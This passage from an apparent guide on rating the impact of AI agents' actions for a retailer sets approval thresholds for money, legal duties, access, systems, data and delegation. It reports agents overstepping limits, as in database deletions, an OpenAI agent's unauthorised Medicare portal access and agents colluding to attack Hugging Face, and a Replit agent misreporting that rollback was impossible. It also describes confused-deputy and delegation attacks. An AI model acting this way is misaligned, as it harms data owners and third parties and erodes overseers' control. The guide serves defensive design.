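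The people rating is 4 if a wrong call could injure someone, make them lose a job or a home, or cut them off from a service they rely on. It is also 4 if the call takes away something that a person outside the conversation already has, such as an order or a place in a queue, and the retailer's records do not show what that person would lose.

Below that, a rating of 3 could cover losses that trouble somebody for weeks, such as a £900 refund that is wrongly refused. A parcel that arrives two days late would be a 2.

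The second sentence of the threshold should cause little delay, though its caution may look excessive for a gym's waiting list. Few calls take something from one customer to give it to another. When the retailer's agent cancels an order, for example, the customer who placed it is in the conversation and has usually asked for the cancellation. Andrew could have answered "no, leave them alone" in a few seconds. The rule would also have covered the agent's "test", because a test on a live system is a real action.

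Rescheduling a delivery is a borderline case. A customer wants her sofa on Friday, when the van is full, and the agent could make room by moving another customer's delivery to Monday. If the records show that the other delivery is a garden bench, the delay is a nuisance and the action rates a 2. If it is a fridge, the other customer might need it to store insulin. Because the records don't show whether this is the case, the action rates a 4 and a person decides.

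When an agent sends messages in someone's name, it can also harm that person. If the agent signs its emails as Priya, who runs customer service, and wrongly accuses a customer of fraud, Priya has to answer for an accusation she never made. A delivery update in her name is unlikely to harm her. A reasonable rule is to rate a message at least 3 if it accuses or dismisses somebody and the recipient would think a named person wrote it.

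### Money

For money, the assessor asks how much could end up in the wrong place and whether the organisation could get it back. Four facts matter:

| Fact | Points to a lower rating | Points to a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Everything that could follow from the call adds up to a small sum | The sum is large, or nobody can work it out beforehand |
| Payee | The retailer has dealt with this account before, or the money goes back to the card that paid | The account has no history with the retailer |
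| Recall | The retailer can cancel the payment before it leaves, or deduct it from a later one | Getting the money back depends on the payee or on a bank |
| Who bears the loss | The retailer | A customer or an employee, which also raises the rating for people |

Most approval rules look only at the amount. IMDA's own examples include payments above a predefined amount and purchases above a limit that the user sets. Such rules are easy to enforce, and for the retailer they could look like this:

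| Total that one wrong call could cost | Money rating |
|---|---|
| Under £500 | 1 |
| £500 to £4,999 | 2 |
| £5,000 to £49,999 | 3 |
| £50,000 or more | 4 |

A spending limit on each call does not catch many small payments that add up to a large sum. A limit on the amount also does not restrict who receives the money.

#### Why a new payee can matter more than the sum

Suppose a retailer's agent overpays a courier by £2,000. The retailer has used this courier every week for six years, so it deducts £2,000 from the next invoice and loses nothing. On the same day, the agent adds a new supplier based on an email and pays it £150. The supplier is a fraudster, so the £150 is lost and the fraudster's account is now on file. If the retailer's software pays any invoice from a supplier on file, and the fraudster sends £30,000 of invoices before the next monthly check, the software will pay those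 too, bringing the total loss to £30,150.

Payments to new payees deserve a higher rating because the worst credible result is worse. A mistaken payment to an established supplier goes to a firm that wants more business and will send another invoice, while a stranger may never intend to reply, and nothing in the retailer's records limits how much more could be sent. New payees are probably also more likely to be fraudulent, but likelihood does not affect the tier.

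This applies less to one-off payments. If the agent sends £150 to a new account and the software doesn't save the account for later use, the retailer can lose at most £150.

#### Why changed payment details count

A change to a supplier's payment details moves no money, but it may be the last point at which anyone decides where the money goes. If the new account number is false, an approver who later checks the payment against the invoice will find nothing wrong, because the supplier is genuine, the invoice is correct and the amount matches. The approver has no reason to question the account number.

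A payroll system that IMDA describes guards against both problems. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and a limit on the total transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never receives the employees' bank account numbers, which stay in a protected part of the system. The limit on the total would not by itself stop a thief from tricking the agent into sending one employee's salary to a different bank account, because the total would not change. The description comes from the company, and IMDA gives no figures on how well the system works.

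Changing a price in the web shop is similar. If the agent lists a £499 television at £4.99, no money moves until customers order it.

The retailer can deal with stored accounts by adding two sentences to its £50,000 threshold:

> If a call adds or changes an account that later payments will use, the amount to count is the retailer's highest monthly total paid to this supplier in the past year or the amount due before the next monthly check, whichever is higher. If there is no payment history, the rating is 4.

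The second sentence may seem too strict for a new supplier of tea bags. The retailer could have its software cap payments to any new supplier at £1,000 a month, and adding this one would then rate a 2.

Because the threshold counts payments from the past year, it covers suppliers that the retailer currently owes nothing. Suppose that in July the agent changes the bank details of a firm that sells Christmas decorations. The retailer paid this firm £60,000 last November, so the change scores a 4. If the threshold counted only the coming month's payments, the change would score a 1, because nothing is due. A monthly check that starts from the payments due would also skip this supplier, so a wrong account number could go unnoticed until the autumn.

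### Legal duties

Here the assessor asks what the organisation would have to do after the call that it did not have to do before, and what rights it would have given up. An action can affect legal duties in three ways:

| Effect on a duty | Examples at the retailer | What remains after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Creates it | Accepting a supplier's terms; promising a refund | The other party can still insist on the agreement or promise |
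| Discharges it | Cancelling a customer's debt; confirming that a supplier has delivered everything | The retailer may have lost its right to collect or complain |
| Breaches it | Sending a false figure to a tax authority; deleting invoices that the law requires it to keep | The retailer may still owe a penalty |

Deleted records are the easiest of these to reverse, if a backup exists and someone restores it before the records are needed. The others are harder to reverse because someone outside the organisation has already received something.

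#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A message can make a firm liable even if it was not meant to commit the firm to anything. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week of the first booking. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

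Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the accuracy of a statement on which a customer reasonably relied. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

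Moffatt won on the basis of a careless statement, not a contract, so a firm cannot protect itself just by preventing its agent from making contracts. It also has to consider how customers will act on what the agent tells them.

The decision is weak authority for anything broader. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list post on the law of obligations titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on tariff terms it did not produce and not saying what kind of chatbot it was using. A court in another country would not have to follow the decision, but a British retailer would be unwise to assume that it could blame its software more successfully.

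#### The UNCITRAL Model Law

Contracts have a more systematic source. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that works to harmonise trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. This one covers any computer system that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening, whether or not its behaviour is predictable, so it covers AI agents. Four of its articles matter for classification:

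- Under Article 5, nobody can deny that a contract is valid solely because no person reviewed what the system did.
- Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed. Without one, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
- Article 8, which states may leave out, lets a party disown some unexpected actions. It applies only if that party could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other side knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected.
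- Article 10 says that using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law.

Attribution determines only whose action it was, and other law determines the consequences, including liability. To identify the user, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The retailer would be the user on all three counts, even if another company hosts the agent. The retailer might have a claim against that company, but the Model Law does not deal with such claims.

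Article 8 helps with some errors. If a buyer orders fifty televisions at £4.99 each, the retailer can plausibly say that it did not expect the price and that the buyer must have realised this. But an ordinary refund promise gives the customer no reason to suspect a mistake, so Article 8 would not help the retailer even in a country that had enacted it.

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on rules in advance, for example that an order above a certain amount counts only once a person has confirmed it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms for business contracts, drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

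The Model Law would not have helped the person at the gym, who had no contract with Andrew, and criminal law may not have helped either. IBTimes UK reports that the relevant Australian offences require proof that somebody knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked a question. People harmed by an agent may have no easy remedy if they have no contract with its user, which is another reason to rate effects on people separately from legal duties.

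#### Why restoring the record does not undo the contract

Suppose a supplier offers the retailer 2,000 chairs at £30 each. The agent emails an acceptance and enters the order in the purchasing database. An hour later, somebody notices that the retailer wanted 200. An engineer restores the database from last night's backup, which removes the order from it.

The retailer still owes the supplier £60,000 for 2,000 chairs after restoring its database from a backup, because offer and acceptance created the contract and the database entry only recorded it. The supplier has the email and may already have ordered the timber. To get out of the contract, the retailer needs the supplier's consent, a right to cancel or some legal ground such as mistake. Restoring the database has made things slightly worse, because the retailer's staff can no longer see an order that is about to arrive.

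When an agent's action creates a legal duty, it is better to ask whether the organisation can end that duty by itself than to ask only whether the agent's change is reversible. An assessor who checks only the database will conclude that the change is reversible, even though the duty may remain after the record is restored.

#### A threshold for legal duties

The sum at stake already appears in the money rating, which counts commitments as well as payments. Under a maximum rule, rating the same sum again under legal duties would usually make no difference. It could still distort the result if the retailer treats three ratings of 3 as a 4. The legal rating should therefore depend on the kind of duty:

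The legal rating is 4 if the call makes a statement to a court, regulator or tax authority, admits that the retailer injured somebody, or deletes the last copy of a record that the law requires the retailer to keep. It is also 4 if the call accepts terms that impose duties the retailer could not end on its own within a month, unless the terms match text the retailer approved in advance.

A rating of 3 fits an agreement that the retailer can leave within the month, or a promise to a whole group of customers. A promise to one customer would be a 2 if it is a kind the retailer makes and keeps every day. Software can do much of this rating before the call runs by checking the recipient's address and comparing the terms with approved texts.

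Free online services are a borderline case. Suppose the agent needs to shrink some product photographs, finds a free website that does this, and clicks "I agree". The click rates a 4 if the terms let the provider keep and reuse whatever its users upload, even after they close their accounts. Without that permission it would rate a 3 at most, because the retailer pays nothing and can close the account at any time. If the software can't determine what the terms allow, it should give the click the highest rating they could justify, which means most clicks on unfamiliar terms will go to a person.

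### A promised refund of £400

This example applies the three categories to one email. A customer has changed her mind about an armchair she bought for £400 ten weeks ago. The retailer accepts change-of-mind returns for 30 days. Its agent misreads the order date and writes to her: "We will refund £400 to your card once we have collected the chair."

The action is a call to the email tool, with the address and the text as its arguments. The target is the customer, and the agent uses the authority of the customer service mailbox. In the worst credible case, the customer orders another armchair because she expects the refund, and the retailer then either pays money it did not owe or breaks its promise.

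| Category | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | If the retailer goes back on its word, she is £400 short, which most customers would find annoying but manageable |
| Money | 1 | The promise covers £400, payable to the card she used for the purchase |
| Legal duties | 2 | It is one promise to one customer, of a kind that the retailer makes every day |

Step 3 does not change these ratings. The email reaches one person, and the retailer cannot take it back once she has read it. A correction might limit the damage, but only if somebody noticed the error before she bought the other chair, because a claim like Moffatt's depends on the customer having relied on the statement. The highest rating is 2, so none of these three categories makes the email high-impact.

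Small changes to the email would alter that:

| Change | New rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is to go to a bank account given in the customer's latest message | Money 2 | A fraudster may have taken over her mailbox, in which case the retailer could pay £400 twice |
| She has written that she needs the money for this month's rent | People 3 | A broken promise could leave her in difficulty for weeks |
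| The agent sends one email with the same promise to 300 customers | Money 4, legal duties 3 | The retailer has committed itself to £120,000 |
| The agent adds that the chair caused her fall | Legal duties 4 | The email admits that the retailer injured somebody |

If the retailer wants a person to decide on large refunds, its approval rule has to cover the email that promises the money as well as the tool call that pays it. Suppose the rule applies to refunds above £250 but is attached only to the refund tool. The agent sends its email on Monday, and no one has to approve it. On Thursday the courier collects the chair and the agent requests the refund, which goes to an approver. She sees that the customer missed the deadline by weeks, but the customer already has the promise in writing and no longer has the chair.

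## Effects on access, systems and data

Changes to access, systems and data can do irreversible harm, even though they mostly happen inside the organisation and look easier to undo than a payment or a promise. An engineer can often restore the old setting in a minute, but by then a stranger may have copied the customer list, or the backups may have been deleted along with the database.

### Access

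An agent affects access when it grants a permission, creates an account, issues a credential or resets a password. The assessor should ask what the recipient could do with the access before someone revokes it.

| Fact | Points to a lower rating | Points to a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| What the access allows | Reading one shared folder | Changing payment details or exporting customer records |
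| Who receives it | An employee, through a phone number already on file | Somebody the retailer knows only from an email |
| How long it lasts | It expires when the job is done | It lasts until somebody remembers to remove it |
| Whether it can spread | The recipient can only use it | The recipient can create accounts or grant permissions |

#### Why revoking access undoes so little

Removing someone's access doesn't undo what they did with it. Suppose that at 9.00 the retailer's agent gives a new supplier a login to the order system that also allows exports of customer records. At 9.40 a manager notices and removes the login. If the supplier is a fraudster, those forty minutes were enough to download 30,000 customers' addresses and create a second login under another name. Removing the first login restores the supplier's original permissions, but it doesn't recover the addresses or disable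 the second login.

Revoking access may not even stop the first login straight away. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that some systems check a permission once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored answer, so an attacker can keep using an outdated "allow" decision. They also describe an attacker who takes over a procurement agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the payments run under the agent's trusted identity, so the organisation may struggle to work out what it has to repair.

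Step 3 of the test therefore rarely lowers an access rating. The main exception is access that nobody can use yet, for example because a new employee's account stays locked until Monday.

#### Rating a credential by everything it opens

A credential can permit more than the task it was created for, so rating it by that task can understate its impact. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. (A production database is the live one that customers and staff depend on.) *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway offers tokens that work for a single project, but this one gave access to everything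 in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broad token the easiest to create.

A threshold for access can borrow from the other categories:

The access rating is the highest rating, in any category, of anything the recipient could do with the new access before it expires. It is always 4 if the recipient could grant access to others or if the agent is changing its own permissions. Sending a password reset link rates 1 if the link goes only to an address or phone number already on file.

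Under the first sentence, a login that can change a large supplier's bank details rates a 4 because changing those details rates a 4. If too many new logins reach 4, the retailer can create narrower roles. The Five Eyes agencies rightly want agents barred from modifying their own privileges, because an agent that can widen its permissions can get round every other limit. Under the last sentence, routine resets don't go to an approver, much as Dayos leaves password resets to its agent. A fraudster who already controlled the customer's mailbox could reset the password without the agent, through the ordinary "forgotten password" page.

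Giving a new login to a warehouse manager who has locked himself out is a borderline case. Suppose he writes at six on a Saturday morning, from a phone the retailer has no record of, and asks for a login that expires in an hour. An hour is still long enough to redirect a van. If his role covers only that day's deliveries, granting the login rates a 3, because a thief posing as him could credibly divert £5,000 of televisions, but not the whole day's stock, since the drivers would notice if every address changed. If the role can also create logins, granting it rates a 4. The agent can avoid the problem by sending the login link to the manager's number on file, provided he still has that phone.

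### Systems

For systems, the assessor asks what would stop working, for how many people and for how long, and whether anyone could still notice the fault and repair it.

A mistake on a test system might take an engineer a morning to fix, while the same mistake in production can stop customers from ordering. But a system labelled as a test system may still be connected to production. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's story about an agent clearing out a test environment that contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files, as well as the stored history that the developer needed to restore them. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it shows how such a mistake could happen but is weak evidence of anything else. Assessors should still take the easy precaution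 of treating a system as a test system only if nothing in it can reach production, which rules out live credentials, links to live files and a shared database.

An action's impact also depends on how many machines it affects. If the agent installs a faulty update on one of the warehouse's sixty handheld scanners, one employee has to borrow another. If a single call installs it on all sixty, dispatch stops. The call is much less serious if the agent has to update one scanner and then wait for somebody to confirm that it works.

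#### Logs, backups and security settings

Some changes do no immediate damage but remove a way to notice or repair other errors. For example, if the agent switches off the nightly backup of the order database, every order still goes out, so an assessor who looked only for immediate damage would rate the change a 1.

The change does affect the ratings of other actions, though. The retailer may have rated dozens of actions at 2 because it could restore last night's copy. Without a backup, all of those ratings are too low, and nobody will know until one of the actions goes wrong. Deleting a log has a similar effect, because the organisation can only undo errors that it can find. Changes to security settings need the same caution. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent meant to maximise uptime, which might disable security updates because installing them means restarting the machine.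 This would serve the agent's goal but leave the machine vulnerable.

The rating should therefore reflect the worst error that the change would hide or make permanent. For logs, the agencies recommend that organisations go beyond an approval step and isolate agents in environments where they cannot write to logs.

#### Microsoft's default for small changes

Programmers often judge a change by its length, since a three-line edit is quicker to review than a three-hundred-line one. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for teams that use agents on the code-hosting service GitHub, advises against that for three folders. It recommends treating any change to workflow, infrastructure or security files as high-risk by default, and describes them as "small diff, big consequence" areas. (A diff is the list of lines that a change adds or removes.)

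Workflow files control how software gets tested and released, so one deleted line could let untested code reach customers. Infrastructure files describe the servers, networks and databases a company runs. Editing a two-digit number in the retailer's files would cut the time it keeps backups from 30 days to 0.

Microsoft's default is useful because software can apply it before the call runs, using only the file's location. It will flag some harmless edits, such as a corrected spelling in a comment, but a reviewer can approve those in seconds. More seriously, it misses dangerous code outside these folders. An edit that misplaces a decimal point in the retailer's pricing code would be treated as ordinary, so the money threshold has to cover it.

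The training unit's sample code reads a risk rating from the agent's plan and, if the rating is "low", carries out the plan without asking anyone. This comes close to letting the agent decide when it needs approval, which the Five Eyes agencies say an agent should never do. Software should check the folder separately, and the result should override the plan's rating.

The retailer's threshold for systems could be:

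The systems rating is 4 if a wrong call could stop customers from ordering, or staff from dispatching orders, for a day or more. It is also 4 if the call deletes, switches off or weakens a log, a backup or a security setting in production, however small the change.

A threshold of a one-day outage roughly matches the £50,000 threshold for money, because a firm with £20 million of yearly revenue takes in about £55,000 a day. An outage of a few hours would rate a 3, and one broken scanner would rate a 1.

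A nearly full disk is a borderline case. The order system will stop when the disk fills, probably this evening, and the agent proposes to delete all logs more than ninety days old. By the threshold, this deletion is a 4, even though doing nothing would stop the shop. The agent could instead copy the old logs to a separate store that it cannot alter, check the copy and then clear the originals. This loses no logs, so the rating can drop to 2. If the retailer already has a policy of deleting logs after ninety days, an ordinary scheduled job can do it instead of the agent.

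### Data

An agent can read, change, delete or disclose data, and each action can go wrong in a different way.

| Operation | What can go wrong | What the retailer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent sees something it had no right or need to see | It can delete stored copies, if it knows where they are |
| Changing | A record is wrong but still looks right, and others rely on it | It can restore the old value, if a history exists and somebody notices |
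| Deleting | The record is gone | It can restore the record, if a backup survives |
| Disclosing | An outsider has the data | Almost nothing, because the outsider can keep a copy |

The assessor considers who gained access to the data and whether the retailer could recover what it had. Changes to data are easy to underrate. A missing delivery address stops the van and prompts someone to investigate, but a wrong address can send the van to another town before anyone notices.

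#### Are read-only actions low-risk?

Many approval schemes let agents read freely. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, offers a baseline in which read-only operations proceed without human approval, while data deletion and external communications need stricter approval. Younesi's R0 tier is based on the same idea. The rule makes sense because most of the retailer's daily calls are probably reads, and a read doesn't change the source.

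An incident in June 2026 shows where the rule fails. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research public spending on medicine for an evaluation gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, quotes a notice OpenAI later sent. According to the notice, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

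The Australian government learned of this almost twelve weeks later:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon.
- On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

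OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The government had not noticed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Unauthorised reading is hard to spot because nothing breaks and no record changes, whereas somebody will eventually look for a file that an agent has deleted.

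The known damage was small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI says the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Apart from the test file, nearly everything the agent did was reading, yet it led to a government taskforce, a forensic investigation and the question of whether somebody had committed an offence. The case doesn't show that an agent reading its own company's stock figures is dangerous.

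#### Conditions for a low-risk read

A better rule lets a read run freely only if it meets conditions on sensitivity, volume and destination:

| Condition | A read that can run freely | A read that needs a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Stock levels, or the order that a customer is asking about | Passwords, access tokens, health details |
| Volume | One customer's record | Every customer's record |
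| Destination | Systems that the retailer has approved for this data | An outside service, or a memory that the agent also uses when it talks to other customers |

Microsoft makes an exception for sensitive data. It allows agents to inspect code by default but puts access to production secrets, such as passwords, in its highest risk level. The amount of data an agent reads matters because a later call could send all of it out. The destination matters even without such a call. Whatever an agent reads goes into its model's input at the next step, so if another company hosts the model, that company receives the data. The retailer should address this in its contract with the host, because it cannot do so for each call.

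These three conditions would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare case, since it seems to have read a small amount of fairly dull material. The agent lacked the authority to read it, so authority has to be a fourth condition. Nobody could have rated the action by the material's contents beforehand, because OpenAI learned what the files contained only after the agent had opened them. The retailer already treats an unknown amount of money as large, and it can likewise treat an unapproved source as sensitive.

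Software can enforce this with a list of approved sources, which may include public web pages in general. It can also detect when a source refuses a request. Marles said the portal had refused the agent certain information before the breach. After a refusal, the agent should stop and a person should decide what happens next.

#### Grigorev's database

People fear deletion more than any other operation, but several owners have recovered data they thought was gone. In the best-documented case, from February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the database behind the course platform DataTalks.Club. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the incident. It was written by the platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who writes the newsletter alexeyondata.

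Grigorev was moving another website to AWS using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a list of those it manages. He had left the list on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of existing systems. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old list across, and the agent replaced the current list with it without his noticing. The old list included the live course platform, so when the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything on the list, it deleted the platform too. If the agent had kept the current list, the same command would have been a reasonable way to delete the duplicates.

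This happened at about 11 pm on 26 February. As far as Grigorev could tell, the automatic backups had disappeared along with the database. He paid for faster support, which added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill, and at about 12.30 am AWS found a backup that he could not see. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the platform came back online with its homework intact, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Fortune (2026) also reported the case, but the details are from Grigorev, who blames himself for relying too much on the agent.

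PocketOS was also lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. At the time, customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to both. An assessor who had tested only the website would have concluded that deletion was reversible.

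An agent's account of whether a deletion is reversible is also unreliable. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database in 2025, it told the user, Lemkin, that rolling back would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway.

These recoveries don't justify a low rating for deletions. Grigorev and PocketOS both depended on their hosting companies for them, and Grigorev's platform was down for a day. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night he restores one to a new database and checks that it works. If an agent deleted his main database now, he would have a recent copy ready to use, so the data rating could reasonably be lower.

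#### A threshold for data

The retailer's threshold has to cover loss, disclosure and reading:

The data rating is 4 if a wrong call could lose or corrupt records that the retailer needs to fill orders or to pay staff and suppliers. It can be lower only if the retailer has restored the same data from a backup in the past month, without outside help, and the call cannot affect that backup. The rating is also 4 if a wrong call could show passwords, card numbers or health details to anyone with no right to see them, or send other personal details of more than 500 people outside the retailer. A read rates 1 if it comes from an approved source, returns no passwords, card numbers or health details, covers at most 20 people and goes only to systems approved for that data. It rates 4 if nobody has approved the source, if the source has already denied the agent access, or if it returns passwords or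 access tokens. Other reads rate 3.

The numbers are examples. Twenty people is enough for an agent that answers emails, but a reporting agent might need more. A single wrong entry that the retailer can correct from the change history is still a 2.

Under the limit on reads, two ways of answering the same question can get different ratings. Suppose a manager asks the agent which sofa sold best in Leeds last year. If the agent has the database count the sales, it receives only a product name and a number, and the read rates a 1. If it fetches 6,000 orders, with names and addresses, and counts the sales itself, the read rates a 3, because 6,000 people's details are now in the agent's history and possibly on another company's servers. This rating applies even if the read stays within approved systems and nobody will misuse the data, because the agent did not need the addresses. The retailer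 can avoid the higher rating by giving the agent a tool that returns only totals.

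## Effects through other agents and through series of actions

An agent can do serious damage through calls that would each be rated low on their own. It might ask a more powerful agent to act, repeat a small payment two hundred times, or read a confidential file and then send an ordinary email. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) calls authorising each action separately "structurally insufficient". An organisation can still classify one call at a time, but the rating has to reflect what the call triggers and what the agent did before it.

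### Delegation

An agent can instruct another agent, create a new one, change an existing one's settings, or write to a memory that others read. None of these actions directly moves money or deletes a customer's record. Any damage depends on what the other agents do next, so the "other agents" category has to measure that.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an attacker who takes over a procurement agent whose output other agents have come to rely on. The attacker gets in through a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and inherits the agent's permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission misuses a trusted program that has it. An assessor who rated the tool on its own would have found little risk.

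The same thing can happen without an attacker. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that leads later steps to order too much or too little. Suppose the retailer's agent writes in a shared memory that no dining chairs are left, although the warehouse has 400. A purchasing agent reads the note and orders 400 more at £30 each, so a single false note commits the retailer to spending £12,000.

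Messages can also matter when nobody intended the agents to communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An approval rule that covered only official channels would have missed every message on that board. The counts are approximate, because the data were incomplete and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. A hacking test is a poor guide to how often a shop's agents would do this.

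#### Rating the instruction or the final action

An organisation could give an instruction the highest tier that its recipient can reach (the ceiling rule). Or it could leave the instruction unrated and apply a tier only where the final action runs (the final-action rule). At the retailer, they would give these results:

| Instruction | Ceiling rule | Final-action rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the purchasing agent whether a table is in stock | A person approves a harmless question, because the purchasing agent can also place large orders | The stock check runs freely |
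| Tell the purchasing agent to reorder the usual chairs | A person approves the request without seeing a quantity | Software holds the order for 2,000 chairs, and the approver sees the £60,000 total |
| Ask a courier's booking agent to collect a sofa | The retailer doesn't know what the courier's agent can do | The booking runs on the courier's system, where the retailer cannot hold it |

The ceiling rule requires a lot of approvals. If the retailer's agent sends the purchasing agent 300 requests a day, checking each for thirty seconds takes two and a half hours, even though most are questions about stock. The rule also fails if somebody widens the receiving agent's permissions after the assessment, because the old ceiling is then too low.

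The final-action rule adds no approvals for messages, and the approver sees the real amount and target. But the final check may have no information about where the request came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "transitive delegation problem", in which the action runs under a valid identity but has lost its connection to what somebody originally authorised. Suppose the customer service agent may refund up to £250, while an accounts agent may refund any sum. A customer persuades the service agent to ask the accounts agent for £4,000. That refund has a money rating of only 2, so it goes through, although the service agent could not have paid it itself.

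The final-action rule is the better default inside one organisation, provided that the organisation passes on the original limits with the task. The accounts agent should then be unable to refund more than £250 on the service agent's behalf. If the organisation cannot check the final action, or cannot pass on the limits, it should use the ceiling rule.

This is consistent with the earlier principle that a person's check never lowers a rating, because the final action gets its own rating, which assumes that nobody checked the instruction. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls the remaining effect the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

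#### Passing on less authority

The retailer can also lower the ceiling by giving the recipient less authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent can do everything its delegator can, from scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources. Either can depend on a condition, such as the data being in the EU.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns scoped delegation into a test that software can apply. An agent may pass on authority only if the new grant stays within its own purpose, types of data, operations and destinations, and allows fewer further handovers. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts creates a second agent to format the summaries, with permission to transform text and return it to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software blocks the grant before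 the second agent receives any work.

The test should include purpose because an action can stay within every other limit and still fall outside the task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter a new contract. In Muruaga's tests, checking calls against a declared purpose cut successful destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent.

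Narrowing authority at each handover is sensible, but *Authorization Architectures* describes it as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Narrowing also does not show whether the original grant was too broad. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some systems use a model to choose the permissions, then use cryptography to stop later agents from expanding them. If the model chooses the wrong permissions, the cryptography still enforces them.

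Delegated authority can also outlast the task. The Five Eyes agencies want to bar agents from unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The record matters when several agents have authorised the same recipient. *Rethinking Access Control* reviews one system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent grant remains valid. This keeps other people's work running, but an engineer who withdraws one grant may wrongly think the agent has lost its access.

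#### When the recipient belongs to another organisation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. Their three levels suggest different ways to rate an instruction:

| Governance | Example | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The retailer's own purchasing agent | The final action |
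| Several organisations follow agreed rules | The courier's booking agent | The most that the agreement lets the courier do or charge |
| No central authority governs the agents | An unknown seller's agent on the open internet | The worst that the message makes possible, treating unknown effects as severe |

Suppose the courier's contract caps each booking at £300. The retailer pays by invoice and can refuse anything above the cap, so a collection request has a money rating of 1. If the courier could take any amount directly from the retailer's account, the retailer could only use the cap to dispute the charge afterwards, so the rating should be higher.

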